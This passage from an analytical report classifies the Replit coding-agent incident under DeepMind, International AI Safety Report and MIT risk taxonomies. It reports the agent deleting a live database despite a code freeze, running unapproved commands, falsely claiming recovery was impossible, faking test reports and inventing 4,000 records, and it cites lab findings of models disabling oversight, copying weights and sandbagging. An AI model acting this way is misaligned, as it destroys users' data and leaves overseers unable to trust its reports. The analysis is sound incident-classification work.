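The invented records come closer to misalignment than the deletion does. An agent that invents 4,000 people and writes them into a database doesn't need to be told that they are fictional. Lemkin also complained about false reports, including one on the system's performance that, according to heise, wrongly stated that almost everything was working. He may have forbidden the agent to invent records, since The Register's report places his remark about telling it something eleven times in capitals directly after the fictional records.

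Shah and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical system. Its developers reward it whenever its code goes into use, so it learns to write weak tests that are easy to pass and to take shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. They call one source of such behaviour specification gaming, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward or training data. The hypothetical system later evades oversight to pursue a long-term goal, and nothing suggests that the Replit agent had one. But their definition also covers misaligned systems with short-term goals, and making an unfinished app look finished could be such a goal.

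The made-up data and the false test report may also have innocent explanations. Programmers routinely fill unfinished apps with sample data, and the agent may have done the same without labeling it. A false test report can come from misreading the test's output. Lemkin did not publish the full exchange, so someone classifying the incident can't rule out these explanations.

The alleged cover-up of the deletion is a weaker argument for misalignment, because the dates of Lemkin's remarks suggest that the agent made the fictional records before the deletion. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a study of how to reconstruct losses caused by AI, however, places the records "apparently in the same incident" and suggests that they masked the deletion.

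### The shared database

The remaining element is Replit's decision to keep development and live data in one database, with no technical way to enforce a freeze. Structural risk looks like the natural category, and one of DeepMind's two descriptions of it seems to fit. Section 4.4 of the paper describes harms that nobody intends and whose causes last long enough for people to counteract them. Nobody at Replit meant to lose customers' data, and the shared database existed before Lemkin started using Replit.

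The paper's opening summary sets a stricter condition, that changing one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. The Replit case does not meet it, because such a change would have prevented the harm. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares the case with two later deletions by programming agents and notes that in each, "the data was saved by a layer the agent could not reach". Such a barrier could also have protected the data from being deleted. Section 4.4 of the DeepMind paper adds that structural problems are unlikely to have a single technical solution, but separating the databases is one.

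A broader definition of structural risk would include this element. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which draws on work by Remco Zwetsloot and by Allan Dafoe, a co-author of DeepMind's paper, explains that people introduced the term because sorting risks into accidents and misuse misses technology's indirect effects. One could argue that competition among programming platforms rewarded speed over safeguards. Lemkin hinted at this when he complained that a company with over $100 million in annual recurring revenue should at least have better guardrails. But commercial pressure contributes to almost any product defect, and there is no evidence of how Replit made this choice.

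The shared database does not fit misalignment or mistakes either, because both concern what an AI system does, and people designed the platform. It is best recorded without a label, as a condition that made the deletion possible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* allows for this, since it does not present its four areas as exhaustive.

### The coding for each element

Google DeepMind's risk areas are not mutually exclusive, so the Replit case as a whole can be classified as both a mistake and misalignment, with each label applied to a different act. Being unsure which label fits the deletion does not justify using both for it, because the system either knew its output would cause that harm or did not.

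| Element | Best-supported coding | Confidence | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Mistake | Low | A log showing that the agent had the freeze instruction and clear signs that the push would drop live tables |
| False recovery claim | Mistake | Moderate | A log showing that the agent had read that a rollback would restore the live data |
| Fabricated data | Misalignment | Low | A transcript in which the agent labelled the records as samples, or Lemkin asked for samples |
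| Platform design | None of the four | Fairly high | Evidence that no single change by Replit could have prevented the loss |

### Whose intent counts

All of DeepMind's definitions except that of structural risks refer to the developer's intent. These definitions are simple to apply when one company trains a model and offers it to the public, as DeepMind does. In the Replit case, Anthropic trained the model, Replit built the agent around it, and Lemkin used the agent to develop an app. The AI Incident Database names Replit as both developer and deployer and does not mention Anthropic. An intrinsic reason can lie in the model's training, which Replit did not carry out, so anyone classifying the incident on the basis of that training would have to consider Anthropic.

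The choice of whose intent counts makes little difference for the deletion. Masad called it unacceptable, Lemkin had forbidden it, and Anthropic is very unlikely to have wanted its model to delete a customer's records. The freeze differs slightly because the user, not a developer, wanted it. But Replit offered the replit.md file so that users could instruct the agent, so it intended the agent to follow those instructions.

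The fabricated data may not count as misalignment in DeepMind's sense, which depends on the developer's intent. Replit may well have wanted its agent to fill a new app with sample records so that users would see something working. If so, the agent acted against Lemkin's intent but in line with its developer's. The false test reports would still be misaligned if the agent knew they were false, since no developer wants those.

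*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 programming sessions, uses the same terms differently. Its "developer" is the person using the agent, and its definition of misalignment includes any failure to carry out an explicit instruction correctly, as long as the user's later objections make the failure visible. By that standard, the deletion counts as misalignment regardless of what the agent knew.

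*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) reaches the same result with a different definition, which counts any action with unauthorised or undesired consequences as misaligned. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of misaligned behaviour in agents, found that when several models misbehaved, they showed partial reasoning about the situation more often than full reasoning. It concludes that misalignment can occur "without full situational awareness". The Replit deletion may therefore count as misalignment under one of these definitions but not under DeepMind's.

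### Criticism and later versions

The blogger thezvi, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, praised DeepMind for publishing its approach but described the four areas as "kind of a taxonomy of fault". They sort harms by whether the user, the AI or nobody in particular is to blame, and thezvi doubts that blame is the best guide to causes. The Replit case partly supports this doubt. The scheme is most useful for analysing the agent's state of mind, which is hard to establish, and least useful for analysing the shared database, even though that is well documented.

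One gap thezvi lists is honest human error, where the AI does what someone wants and the person was wrong to want it. The suggested fix is to widen the mistakes category to include human ones. It would then cover Replit's database design and Lemkin's failure to realise that his live data was not stored separately. thezvi considers the list nearly complete if each area is read broadly, and sees more danger in reading them too narrowly. But for the Replit agent, reading misalignment broadly creates a problem, because it then includes most of what the paper calls mistakes.

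Anca Dragan, a co-author of the paper, has also distinguished accidents from misalignment in a different way. In a talk titled *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan lists four similar categories and describes an accident as an AI causing a bad outcome "not on purpose". Purpose is a narrower test than the paper's test of knowledge. If an agent knew a push might destroy data and ran it anyway to get an app working, the result would be an accident by Dragan's definition but misalignment by the paper's.

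DeepMind's later work on misalignment includes version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to what its models can do. A reposted press article, *DeepMind AI safety report explores the perils of “misaligned” AI*, reports that this version takes an "exploratory approach" to misalignment and describes no change to the four areas. It says a misaligned AI might ignore human instructions or produce fraudulent outputs, which would cover the Replit agent without anyone having to establish what the agent knew. A coder who cites DeepMind should therefore cite the April 2025 paper by title and date, because Shah and colleagues expect their approach to evolve.

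## Applying the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report gives a firmer answer than DeepMind's scheme because its definitions depend on what an AI system does, not on what it knows. Under the February 2026 edition, the deletion is a malfunction, specifically a reliability challenge, and not a loss of control. The false recovery claim is harder to classify because it also partly meets the edition's definition of deception. The edition has no separate category for the shared database.

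### Malfunctions in the two editions

Malicious use is the easiest of the Report's three risk groups to rule out, since nobody in the Replit case was trying to do harm. The Report notes that an outsider can deliberately make an agent fail by hiding instructions in a website or database that the agent reads, but no account of the deletion suggests that anyone did this.

The 2026 edition describes systemic risks as those that come from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. It covers two, effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, while the first edition covered six. The loss of one database is not a systemic risk, although part of the autonomy section applies to Lemkin's situation. That section discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In one experiment with 2,784 participants,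 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. Lemkin at first believed the agent's claim that a rollback would not work, though Replit's documentation gave some reason to doubt it. Automation bias may help explain why he believed it.

The remaining category is malfunctions, which the 2026 edition divides into reliability challenges and loss of control. The January 2025 edition also listed bias, but nobody has suggested that the agent treated any group of people unfairly.

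The International AI Safety Report doesn't seem to classify the deletion. The first edition came out before it happened, and the 2026 edition's section on malfunctions doesn't mention it. Two shorter updates were published between the editions. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October, covers new capabilities and doesn't mention Replit. *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in November, covers safeguards, and its main text doesn't mention Replit either.

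The reliability label has a little indirect support. The first edition lists the OECD's incident monitor as one way to track reliability failures after a product's release, and the OECD entry on Replit says the event raised concerns about "AI reliability and safeguards". This is weak evidence, since the same entry is wrong about permanent data loss.

### What counts as reliable

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report defines reliability as a system's ability to "consistently perform its intended function", while the 2026 edition refers to what "the developer or user" intended. The deletion is a reliability failure under either definition, since neither Lemkin nor Replit wanted it.

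The single deletion is enough to classify as a reliability issue because the 2026 edition counts individual failures, including legal briefs that cite non-existent precedents. A strict coder might object that both definitions describe a system's general performance, and that an agent that obeys 999 freezes and breaks one could still be fairly reliable. But Lemkin's other complaints, including a second freeze that he said the agent broke within seconds, make it unlikely that this was a rare lapse.

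The word "or" in the 2026 definition is a bigger problem, at least for the fabricated data. If Replit wanted sample records and Lemkin did not, the agent did what Replit intended but not what Lemkin intended. The edition doesn't specify whether a system has to satisfy both the developer and the user. Requiring both seems better, because the section is about harm to people who depend on these systems, and a feature that works as its developer planned can still harm a user.

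The choice of heading doesn't depend on whether the agent ignored the freeze instruction or no longer had it in context, because either way it failed to do what Lemkin intended. The missing log, which left the DeepMind coding of the deletion at low confidence, matters here only for deciding what kind of reliability failure this was.

The shared database, however, doesn't fit well under a heading for unreliable AI systems. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the first edition, argues that reliability is related to safety but distinct from it, and the Replit case is a good example. The push may have done exactly what such commands are supposed to do. If the agent was also following its normal routine for repairing an app, as the models in Wang and colleagues' reruns were, then each part may have worked more or less as built, and together they still destroyed live data.

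The first edition of the International AI Safety Report comes closer to covering the shared database. It attributes reliability problems partly to technical limits and partly to misconceptions about what the technology can do, and adds that a lack of guardrails can lead people to rely on it too much. It also says companies make this worse when they have an incentive to release products before evaluating them properly. Lemkin's team had a misconception, but it was about where their data was stored, not about the model. Someone classifying the incident can reasonably record the shared database as a contributing cause of a reliability failure, but not as a malfunction in its own right.

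### Five kinds of reliability failure

The International AI Safety Report now lists five kinds of documented reliability failure: hallucination, basic reasoning failure, failure on unfamiliar inputs, tool use failure and failure among several agents. The first edition listed only three, none of them about agents using tools. Someone classifying the deletion with that edition would have struggled to place it anywhere except under common-sense reasoning.

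Tool use failure fits the deletion best. One of the edition's examples is an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to a third-party tool. The Replit agent likewise used a legitimate tool in a way that harmed its user. The other example, a failure of short-term working memory, would fit even better if the freeze instruction was no longer in the agent's context.

The incident may also be a basic reasoning failure, a category that includes failing to infer simple causal relationships, such as what a database push will delete. Wang and colleagues' reruns suggest that models do make this kind of error. Both labels can apply, because "tool use" describes where the failure happened and "reasoning" describes a possible cause, but only "tool use" has good support in the public evidence.

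There is little reason to classify the deletion as "out-of-distribution", the edition's term for a failure on unfamiliar inputs. Its example is a system that misclassifies images when the lighting or background changes. Sharing a live database with development is odd by professional standards, but it was normal on Replit at the time. The empty query results might have confused the agent, but programmers get such results every day. The label would also require some sign that the agent behaved well in familiar conditions, and Lemkin's account of the preceding week is evidence against that.

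Multi-agent failure covers miscoordination and conflict between AI agents. The public accounts describe one agent and one user, so this row is empty.

Hallucination fits the false recovery claim well. The first edition defines it as inaccurate or misleading information generated by an AI system, with no condition about what the system believed. The 2026 edition's examples include a system that told bereaved passengers about reduced fares that didn't exist. The Replit agent also misinformed a customer about what a company offered, but it denied a feature that did exist.

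Masad's explanation, that the agent lacked the right internal documents, would have fit the first edition's row for "contextual knowledge failures", whose examples were inaccurate medical information and outdated information about events. The 2026 edition lists similar examples under hallucination, so someone using it to classify the incident no longer has to decide whether the agent invented its answer or was badly informed.

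The fabricated data are harder to classify. The AI Incident Database lists them alongside fabricated test results, which are a clear case of hallucination. But the edition's examples of hallucination are all false information that someone might take as fact, so the 4,000 fictional people count as hallucinations only if the agent passed them off as real, not if they were sample data.

| Kind of failure | Deletion | False recovery claim | Fabricated data |
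|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | No | Best fit | Best fit, if the agent presented the data as real |
| Basic reasoning failure | Possible cause | Possible, if it had read the public guide | No evidence |
| Unfamiliar or unusual input | Weak case | No evidence | No evidence |
| Tool use failure | Best fit | Possible, if it could have looked up the answer | Possible, since it wrote the records through a tool |
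| Multi-agent failure | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

### Loss of control

The Replit deletion was not a loss of control under either of the Report's definitions, although an agent that deletes a live database against its user's instructions sounds out of control in the everyday sense. The Report reserves the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and treats present-day unintended behaviour as a reliability problem. The first edition used the wording "no clear path to regaining control", which the 2026 edition keeps in its summary.

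The first edition defines "control" as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt its behaviour when it acts in unwanted ways. Lemkin's written instructions didn't reliably adjust the agent's behaviour, but there is no sign that the agent resisted being halted. He went on questioning it, had it write an apology and kept building with it for days. Replit could also change what the agent was able to access, and Fortune reports that the company did so by separating the databases.

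Regaining control of the agent is different from recovering the data. The rollback was quick and easy, but the event would still have been a reliability failure even if the rollback had failed. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a later incident in which an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wiped a car-rental software company's database and all its backups, which led to a 30-hour outage. Nine seconds is too short for anyone to step in, but the incident would be a loss of control in the Report's sense only if nobody could have stopped the agent afterwards.

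Lemkin's situation somewhat resembles only one version of loss of control, which the first edition calls passive. In this version, people hand decisions to AI systems that are too fast or opaque to oversee, or stop checking because they trust the results. Vibe coding encourages something similar on a small scale. But the 2026 edition leaves the passive kind out of its loss of control section and describes it as over-reliance on AI for important functions of society, and one founder's prototype is far from being such a function.

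### The three conditions

The International AI Safety Report lists three conditions that would allow a loss of control: AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. The Replit incident partly meets all three.

The relevant capabilities include acting autonomously, deceiving people, evading oversight, recognising when being tested, and copying oneself to new computers. The Replit agent could act on its own through tools. It may also have evaded oversight in a weak sense, because Lemkin's instructions required it to show him all proposed changes first and it ran the push without doing so. The Second Key Update notes that some developers have built such confirmation into their products, so the agent can't proceed until the user agrees. Lemkin's instruction was only a sentence in a file, which the agent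 could violate without disabling anything.

The edition's examples are more troubling. In one set of lab tests, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it when confronted. In other tests, models copied what they took to be their own weights to new servers, or scored lower after learning that a high score would restrict their use. Nobody has reported anything like this from the Replit agent. The edition also stresses that a real loss of control would require several such capabilities working together over a long period.

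Propensity is harder to rule out because the edition uses the word "misaligned" loosely. It applies the word to systems that tend to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society, depending on the context. For example, it calls an early chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail misaligned simply because nobody intended those outputs. By that standard, the Replit agent was also misaligned, regardless of what it knew. Elsewhere, however, the edition describes misaligned systems as having goals that conflict with people's intentions, and there is no good evidence that the agent had such a goal.

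The edition describes two ways misalignment can arise, and either might have contributed to the incident. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but not more accurate. An agent with similar training might well produce an app that only looks finished. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Similarly, an agent that has learned to repair whatever is broken might keep making repairs during a freeze. These explanations are speculative for the Replit agent, but they show that a tendency can conflict with a user's wishes without being aimed at escaping control, which is the propensity the edition focuses on.

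The edition considers how critical the systems around an AI are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. Its examples of critical systems are energy grids, financial systems and cloud platforms. SaaStr's contact records are far less critical than any of these. The Replit agent rates higher on access and permissions because it could reach live data and run commands without approval. Access and permissions are the Report's most useful terms for describing Replit's design, but they appear in the section on loss of control, not the one on reliability, where this incident belongs.

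### Deception without intent

The International AI Safety Report defines deception as behaviour that "systematically produces false beliefs in others", including beliefs about the system's own actions. The agent seems to have given Lemkin such a belief with its false claim about recovering the data. The definition is based only on observable effects, so it doesn't matter whether the agent made up its answer or didn't know about the rollback.

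The classification then depends on what "systematically" means, which the edition doesn't explain. If it means "repeatedly", the agent comes close to qualifying, given Lemkin's other complaints about false reports. If it means that the behaviour reliably misleads people across many situations, one user's experience can't establish it. That would require running the same agent with many users and counting how often they came away with false beliefs.

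On either reading, the definition does not clearly separate deception from hallucination. A model that often gives confident wrong answers regularly leaves people with false beliefs, and the edition treats that as a reliability problem a few pages earlier. The same sentence from the Replit agent could therefore fit both sections.

The better solution is to code the claim as hallucination and note that it partly meets the definition of deception. The International AI Safety Report lists capabilities to help readers judge how close AI systems are to being able to undermine human control, not to classify incidents. A system can show one of these capabilities without any loss of control. The claim also did not protect the agent from oversight, since it gave Lemkin more reason to intervene.

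### How long the Report's limits hold

Part of the Report's case against present-day loss of control rests on what agents could not do when it was written, and those passages quickly became outdated. The 2026 edition, whose evidence stops before December 2025, states that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control, that agents "reliably fail on longer tasks", and that they can't yet plan and book travel. It estimates that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The First Key Update, published in October 2025, gave a figure of over two hours, but for tasks that agents completed only half the time.

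By December 2026, agents could often complete tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day. The 2026 edition predicted rapid change, noting that the length of tasks agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its statements about agents' limits are therefore best read as describing late 2025.

The report's account of AI systems' limits covers the period of the Replit deletion. The 2026 edition names Claude 4, the model family that The Stack identified behind Lemkin's agent, as an example of "nascent autonomous capabilities". The classification doesn't depend on those limits, because Lemkin and Replit could still stop the agent. Anyone classifying an incident from late 2026 couldn't assume that the system was too weak to escape control, and would have to check whether anyone could still halt it.

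## Applying the MIT AI Risk Repository

MIT's scheme is the only one of the three with a published classification of the Replit deletion. The AI Incident Database lists the deletion as incident 1152, which a language model labeled as lack of capability or robustness (subdomain 7.3), caused by an AI, unintentional and post-deployment. These labels fit the deletion well, but they omit the agent's false claim about recovery and the role of the people who designed the platform.

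### Which entity caused it

The Causal Taxonomy in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* has three factors, and a coder picks one option for each. The first factor, entity, is "AI" for a risk "due to a decision or action made by an AI system," "human" for one due to a decision or action by people, and "other" for any remaining cause or ambiguous case.

The deletion itself is easy to code as "AI" because Masad confirmed that the agent deleted the data, and Lemkin had neither requested nor approved the command.

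A coder who puts more weight on the platform's design could record the cause as "human". Slattery and colleagues code whichever entity a source presents as the main cause, and they give choosing poor training data as an example of a human cause. Replit's decision to keep development and live data in one database is comparable. A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express, whose report the AI Incident Database reproduces, that "the main change" after the incident was to separate the two. This is some evidence that Replit saw the shared database as the underlying problem, but companies tend to make quick fixes first, and adding a second database is much easier than building an agent that never runs the wrong command.

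If a coder has to choose one entity for the whole event and thinks the agent and the design contributed equally, the right answer is "other", which Slattery and colleagues use when several levels of a factor apply, but it is also the least informative answer. Coding the deletion as "AI" and the platform design as "human" avoids this problem.

### What "intentional" means

The second factor is intent. A risk is intentional if it is due to "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" and unintentional if the outcome was unexpected. "Other" is for risks whose source doesn't make the intent clear.

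MIT's sense of "intentional" differs from the everyday one because it doesn't require anyone to want the outcome. If the Replit agent expected its database push to empty the tables and ran it anyway to get the app working, the data loss would be intentional in MIT's sense, even though the loss was no use to the agent. If the agent knowingly broke the freeze but expected the push to be harmless, the loss would be unintentional. The classification therefore depends on whether the agent expected the command to cause data loss, not on whether it broke the freeze.

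The public evidence suggests that the agent did not expect to lose the data. Fortune lists three things the agent admitted to when questioned: running unauthorised commands, panicking at empty queries, and ignoring an instruction to get human approval. None of these is an admission that it expected the loss. The agent also wrote that it had assumed the push was safe. This is weak evidence, but there is no better evidence that the deletion was intentional, so "unintentional" is the best label.

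The intent label could change depending on how the coder describes the outcome. If the outcome is "the agent changed the database during a freeze", it was intentional, because a push is meant to change the database. If the outcome is "Lemkin lost his records", it was probably unintentional. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second is better here because the taxonomy classifies risks, which Slattery and colleagues define as possible "unfortunate" occurrences, and the loss was the unfortunate part. A coder should still record which outcome the label refers to.

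The definition also doesn't specify whose expectation counts. One of Slattery and colleagues' examples of an intentional risk is an AI that someone has deliberately programmed to deceive, so there it is the programmer who expects the outcome. This makes little difference in the Replit case, since neither Lemkin nor Replit expected the loss either. The taxonomy also has no option for outcomes that someone should have expected but didn't. An experienced programmer might argue that the Replit loss was one of these, because anyone who runs such a command on a live database should expect trouble.

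This separate question about intent is fairly recent. Slattery and colleagues adapted their taxonomy from one that Yampolskiy published in 2016, which distinguished "on purpose" from "by mistake" only for causes outside the AI. It put dangers from the system itself under a single heading, "independently". The MIT team separated entity from intent, which made it possible to record that an AI did something harmful by accident. Incident 1152 now has that label.

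The other elements have to be classified separately. The false recovery claim is unintentional if Masad is right that the agent lacked the relevant documents. "Other" is the best label for the fabricated data. The agent must have expected to produce fictional records, but the harm was that Lemkin might take them for real people, and nobody knows whether the agent expected that. The platform design also counts as unintentional, because Replit chose the shared database on purpose but presumably didn't expect a customer to lose his data as a result.

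### When it happened

Timing is the simplest factor. "Post-deployment" means "after the AI model has been trained and deployed", and Slattery and colleagues consider a product deployed once end users, not just its developers, are using it.

The deletion happened after deployment. The AI system in question is Replit's agent, which was on sale, and Lemkin was one of its end users. The OECD entry similarly places the harm in the system's "use phase". Lemkin's own app was unfinished and may have had no users, so someone classifying the incident by the app rather than the agent might place the deletion in development.

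The timing of the shared database risk is harder to classify. The paper's example of a pre-deployment risk is a vulnerability caused by a programming error, and a flawed design is similar to that. But Replit kept the design in place while customers were using it, so "other", which includes risks that occur both before and after deployment, fits slightly better than "pre-deployment".

### Choosing between 7.1 and 7.3

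Slattery and colleagues began the Domain Taxonomy with a list of language-model risks that Weidinger and others published in 2022, which covered subjects such as misinformation and malicious use. Failures of AI systems were among the most common risks that did not fit the list, so the team added a seventh domain for safety, failures and limitations. Both of the main candidates for classifying the deletion are in this domain.

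The first sentence of the short definition of subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", covers AI systems that act in conflict with "human goals or values, especially the goals of designers or users". The deletion fits that sentence because Lemkin was a user who wanted to keep his data and have nothing changed, and the agent acted against both wishes.

An agent can belong in 7.1 without seeking power or self-proliferating, neither of which the Replit agent attempted. Both appear in the definition's second sentence, which describes what misaligned behaviour "may" involve, so they are not conditions. In the paper, misaligned behaviour may result in an AI using dangerous capabilities such as deception, while on the website it may result from an AI using them, but neither wording requires an agent to seek power.

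The first sentence alone is too broad, because nearly every failure conflicts with some user's goals. A spam filter that hides a wanted email conflicts with the user's goals, but few people would say the filter was pursuing goals of its own. The subdomain's name limits the category to systems that have such goals. The paper's longer description narrows it much further, to AI that might match or exceed human intelligence, resist being shut down and cause permanent harm. The Replit deletion fits the first sentence, may or may not fit the name, and is far from fitting the longer description.

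The definition of 7.1 lists two ways developers can accidentally introduce misaligned behaviour: reward hacking, which is much the same as DeepMind's specification gaming, and goal misgeneralisation, as in the experiment where an agent ignored a coin after researchers moved it. If either caused the push, 7.1 would be the better label. Both are possible, but there is no direct evidence for either.

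Subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", covers AI systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions". Slattery and colleagues' longer description calls it a broad set of risks in which a system fails to fulfil its intended purpose, and lists four ways this can happen:

1. The system lacks a skill that the task requires, or has only a poor version of it.
2. It meets data or conditions that its training did not anticipate.
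3. It can't handle unusual changes in its input, including noise and invalid inputs.
4. Its designers made errors or oversights, such as leaving out technical safeguards.

The first route fits if the agent didn't work out what its command would do. In Wang and colleagues' reruns of the incident, newer models wiped the records while testing a repair, which makes this plausible. The second route has little support because the agent had behaved badly in ordinary conditions all week. The third would apply if a fault caused the empty query results and the agent reacted badly to them, but the only source for those queries is the agent's own text.

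The fourth route matters most for the comparison with the other schemes. Slattery and colleagues describe "a lack of comprehensive technical safeguards" against unintended consequences as a common design oversight. That fits a platform where one command could reach live data and no setting could enforce a freeze. The shared database can therefore go under 7.3 along with the deletion, whereas neither of the other schemes gives it a category of its own.

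One argument against 7.3 is that an agent that can read "no more changes" and refrain from making changes is capable of obeying, so calling its disobedience a lack of capability assumes an innocent explanation. The long description partly resolves this objection, because an agent that ignores its user has failed to fulfil its intended purpose, whatever the reason. But the name and short definition suggest inability, and a reader who sees only the label will probably assume that the agent tried to obey and couldn't.

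Both subdomains can therefore be stretched to cover the deletion. Slattery and colleagues accept that their domains overlap, and their rule for such cases is to choose the "single most relevant category". That rule favours 7.3, because it fits whether the agent misunderstood the command, lost the instruction or ran on a badly designed platform. Subdomain 7.1 fits better only if the agent had a goal that competed with Lemkin's.

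### The false claim and the user's trust

The false recovery claim belongs in a different domain, under subdomain 3.1, "False or misleading information". This subdomain covers AI systems that "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information" and so give users inaccurate beliefs. Lemkin believed for a time that his data were gone. The definition also mentions material harm to people who act on false beliefs. In this case, that harm was at most a short delay in restoring the database.

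Slattery and colleagues say common sources of such errors include noisy training data, randomness in how a model produces text, outdated knowledge, and training that encourages a model to agree with its user. Masad's explanation, that documents were missing, is closest to outdated knowledge.

The word "inadvertently" in the short definition of 3.1 would exclude a deliberate lie by the agent. The longer description excludes only cases in which humans intend harm. It separates misinformation from disinformation, which people spread on purpose and which is classified separately under malicious uses. Nothing published so far suggests that the agent knew a rollback would work, but if a log showed that it did, the claim would no longer fit the short definition of 3.1 and would move to 7.1, which lists deception among its behaviours.

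The fabricated data could fit either of the same two subdomains, 3.1 or 7.1. A false test report fits 3.1 if the agent misread the test. An agent seems less likely to invent 4,000 people by accident, and doing so to make an unfinished app look finished would resemble reward hacking, which belongs in 7.1. Subdomain 7.1 is therefore the best guess, but with low confidence, because the invented people may be ordinary sample data, which may not need a risk label.

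Subdomain 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", covers users "anthropomorphizing, trusting, or relying on AI systems". Slattery and colleagues explain that trust causes harm when it exceeds what the system can do. Hackread's *Replit AI Agent Deletes Sensitive Data Despite Explicit Instructions* reports that Lemkin worked with the agent for over a week and kept building with it despite encountering "hallucinations". Someone applying the subdomain strictly could also count the apology he had the agent write as anthropomorphizing.

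Yet Lemkin wasn't trusting the agent blindly when he forbade all changes and complained publicly about its false reports. His written instruction to show him every proposed change was an attempt to rely on the agent less, and his mistake was trusting it to follow that instruction. Subdomain 5.1 better fits his acceptance of the agent's claim about the rollback, which he could have checked by trying one. It is a reasonable secondary label for that moment, but using it as the main label for the event would place most of the responsibility on the customer.

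The incident does not fit MIT's fourth domain, on malicious actors and misuse, because all three of its subdomains involve people using AI to harm or exploit others. A coder might still choose that domain because the OECD entry attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction and misuse".

| Element | Entity | Intent | Timing | Subdomain | Confidence in subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Moderate |
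| False recovery claim | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment | 3.1 False or misleading information | Fairly high |
| Fabricated data | AI | Other | Post-deployment | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals, or else 3.1 | Low |
| Platform design | Human | Unintentional | Other | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Moderate |

### How the published label came about

The published label for incident 1152 matches the table's first row. The database marks the label "Machine-Classified", and its page on the MIT taxonomy credits the automatic classifications to Simon Mylius's work.

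Mylius describes a tool that sends two requests per incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. In the first, the model reads the raw reports, summarises the incident, lists the harms and assigns the domain, subdomain and causal labels. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm using only the structured list of harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to misclassifications. The tool stores a short justification for every decision and a rating of whether the reports contained enough information. The entry for incident 1152 displays the labels but not the justifications.

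The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the tracker still used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify incidents. The Stack named Sonnet 4 as one of the two models behind Lemkin's agent, so the same model may have both caused the incident and classified it. There is no sign that this influenced the classification, which names AI as the cause.

The label also depends on what the model read. The database lists five press reports for the incident, three with headlines that accuse the product of lying or telling "fibs". A fourth, from Tom's Hardware, quotes the agent as writing "I violated explicit instructions". A coder who followed Slattery and colleagues' rule of coding risks as their sources present them could have entered "intentional" based on these reports. The model's label, "unintentional", makes sense if it applies to the deletion and not to the statements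 that followed.

The choice of 7.3 may not mean much, because the model rarely chose any other subdomain in the same domain. The totals on the database's taxonomy page cover 988 classified incidents, of which 261 are in the domain for safety, failures and limitations. The model put 253 of those in 7.3, leaving at most eight for 7.1 and the other subdomains combined. But in the repository of possible risks, 7.1 is almost as common as 7.3.

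Reported incidents may seldom involve an AI with goals of its own, since many press reports describe chatbots and cars that simply make mistakes. The model may also label anything that looks like a malfunction 7.3 by default. The totals are consistent with both explanations. Either way, a 7.3 label from this source is only weak evidence against 7.1, because the model would probably have assigned 7.3 to most cases like this one.

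The model also rarely uses "other". It chose that option for entity in 8 of the 988 incidents and for intent in 12, while Slattery and colleagues used it for 20% of the repository's risks on entity and 31% on intent. Real events should be ambiguous less often because they come with more detail than a line in a list of risks, but 12 still looks low for intent, since news reports seldom establish what an AI system expected to happen. The "unintentional" label for incident 1152 may partly reflect a tendency to give definite answers.

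### What a single subdomain leaves out

Someone who searches the database for misinformation won't find incident 1152 under that label, even though the false recovery claim is one of its better documented parts. The entry's "AI" label also doesn't show that people had designed a platform where the agent could reach live data. Both details are missing because the model must choose one category in each taxonomy.

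The June 2026 update suggests a different method, in which a model would score the relevance of every category. The Replit deletion might then score high on 7.3, fairly high on 3.1 and lower on 7.1 and 5.1. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a language model to classify each incident three times and kept every category that appeared at least twice, so an incident could have more than one. Repetition removes labels that the model picks at random, but not errors that it makes every time.

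Neither method records which act a label belongs to. An incident tagged with both 7.3 and 3.1 might involve one false statement that was also a capability failure, or a deletion followed by a false statement. Coding each element separately keeps that information, but it turns the Replit incident into four records, which anyone counting incidents would have to recombine.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) notes that the MIT taxonomies were made for risks, and lists their mismatch with records of real incidents as an open question, along with how to decide where one incident begins and ends. Sidhu and colleagues think several classification schemes can be useful if they answer different questions, and they don't regard competing labels as a defect in themselves. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people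 may classify the same incident differently.

The AI Risk Repository also describes its Domain Taxonomy as a classification of harms, but that description doesn't fit the Replit case. "Lack of capability or robustness" is a cause of the failure, and the label would be the same whether the agent had deleted a holiday photo or a hospital's records.

### Versions and severity scores

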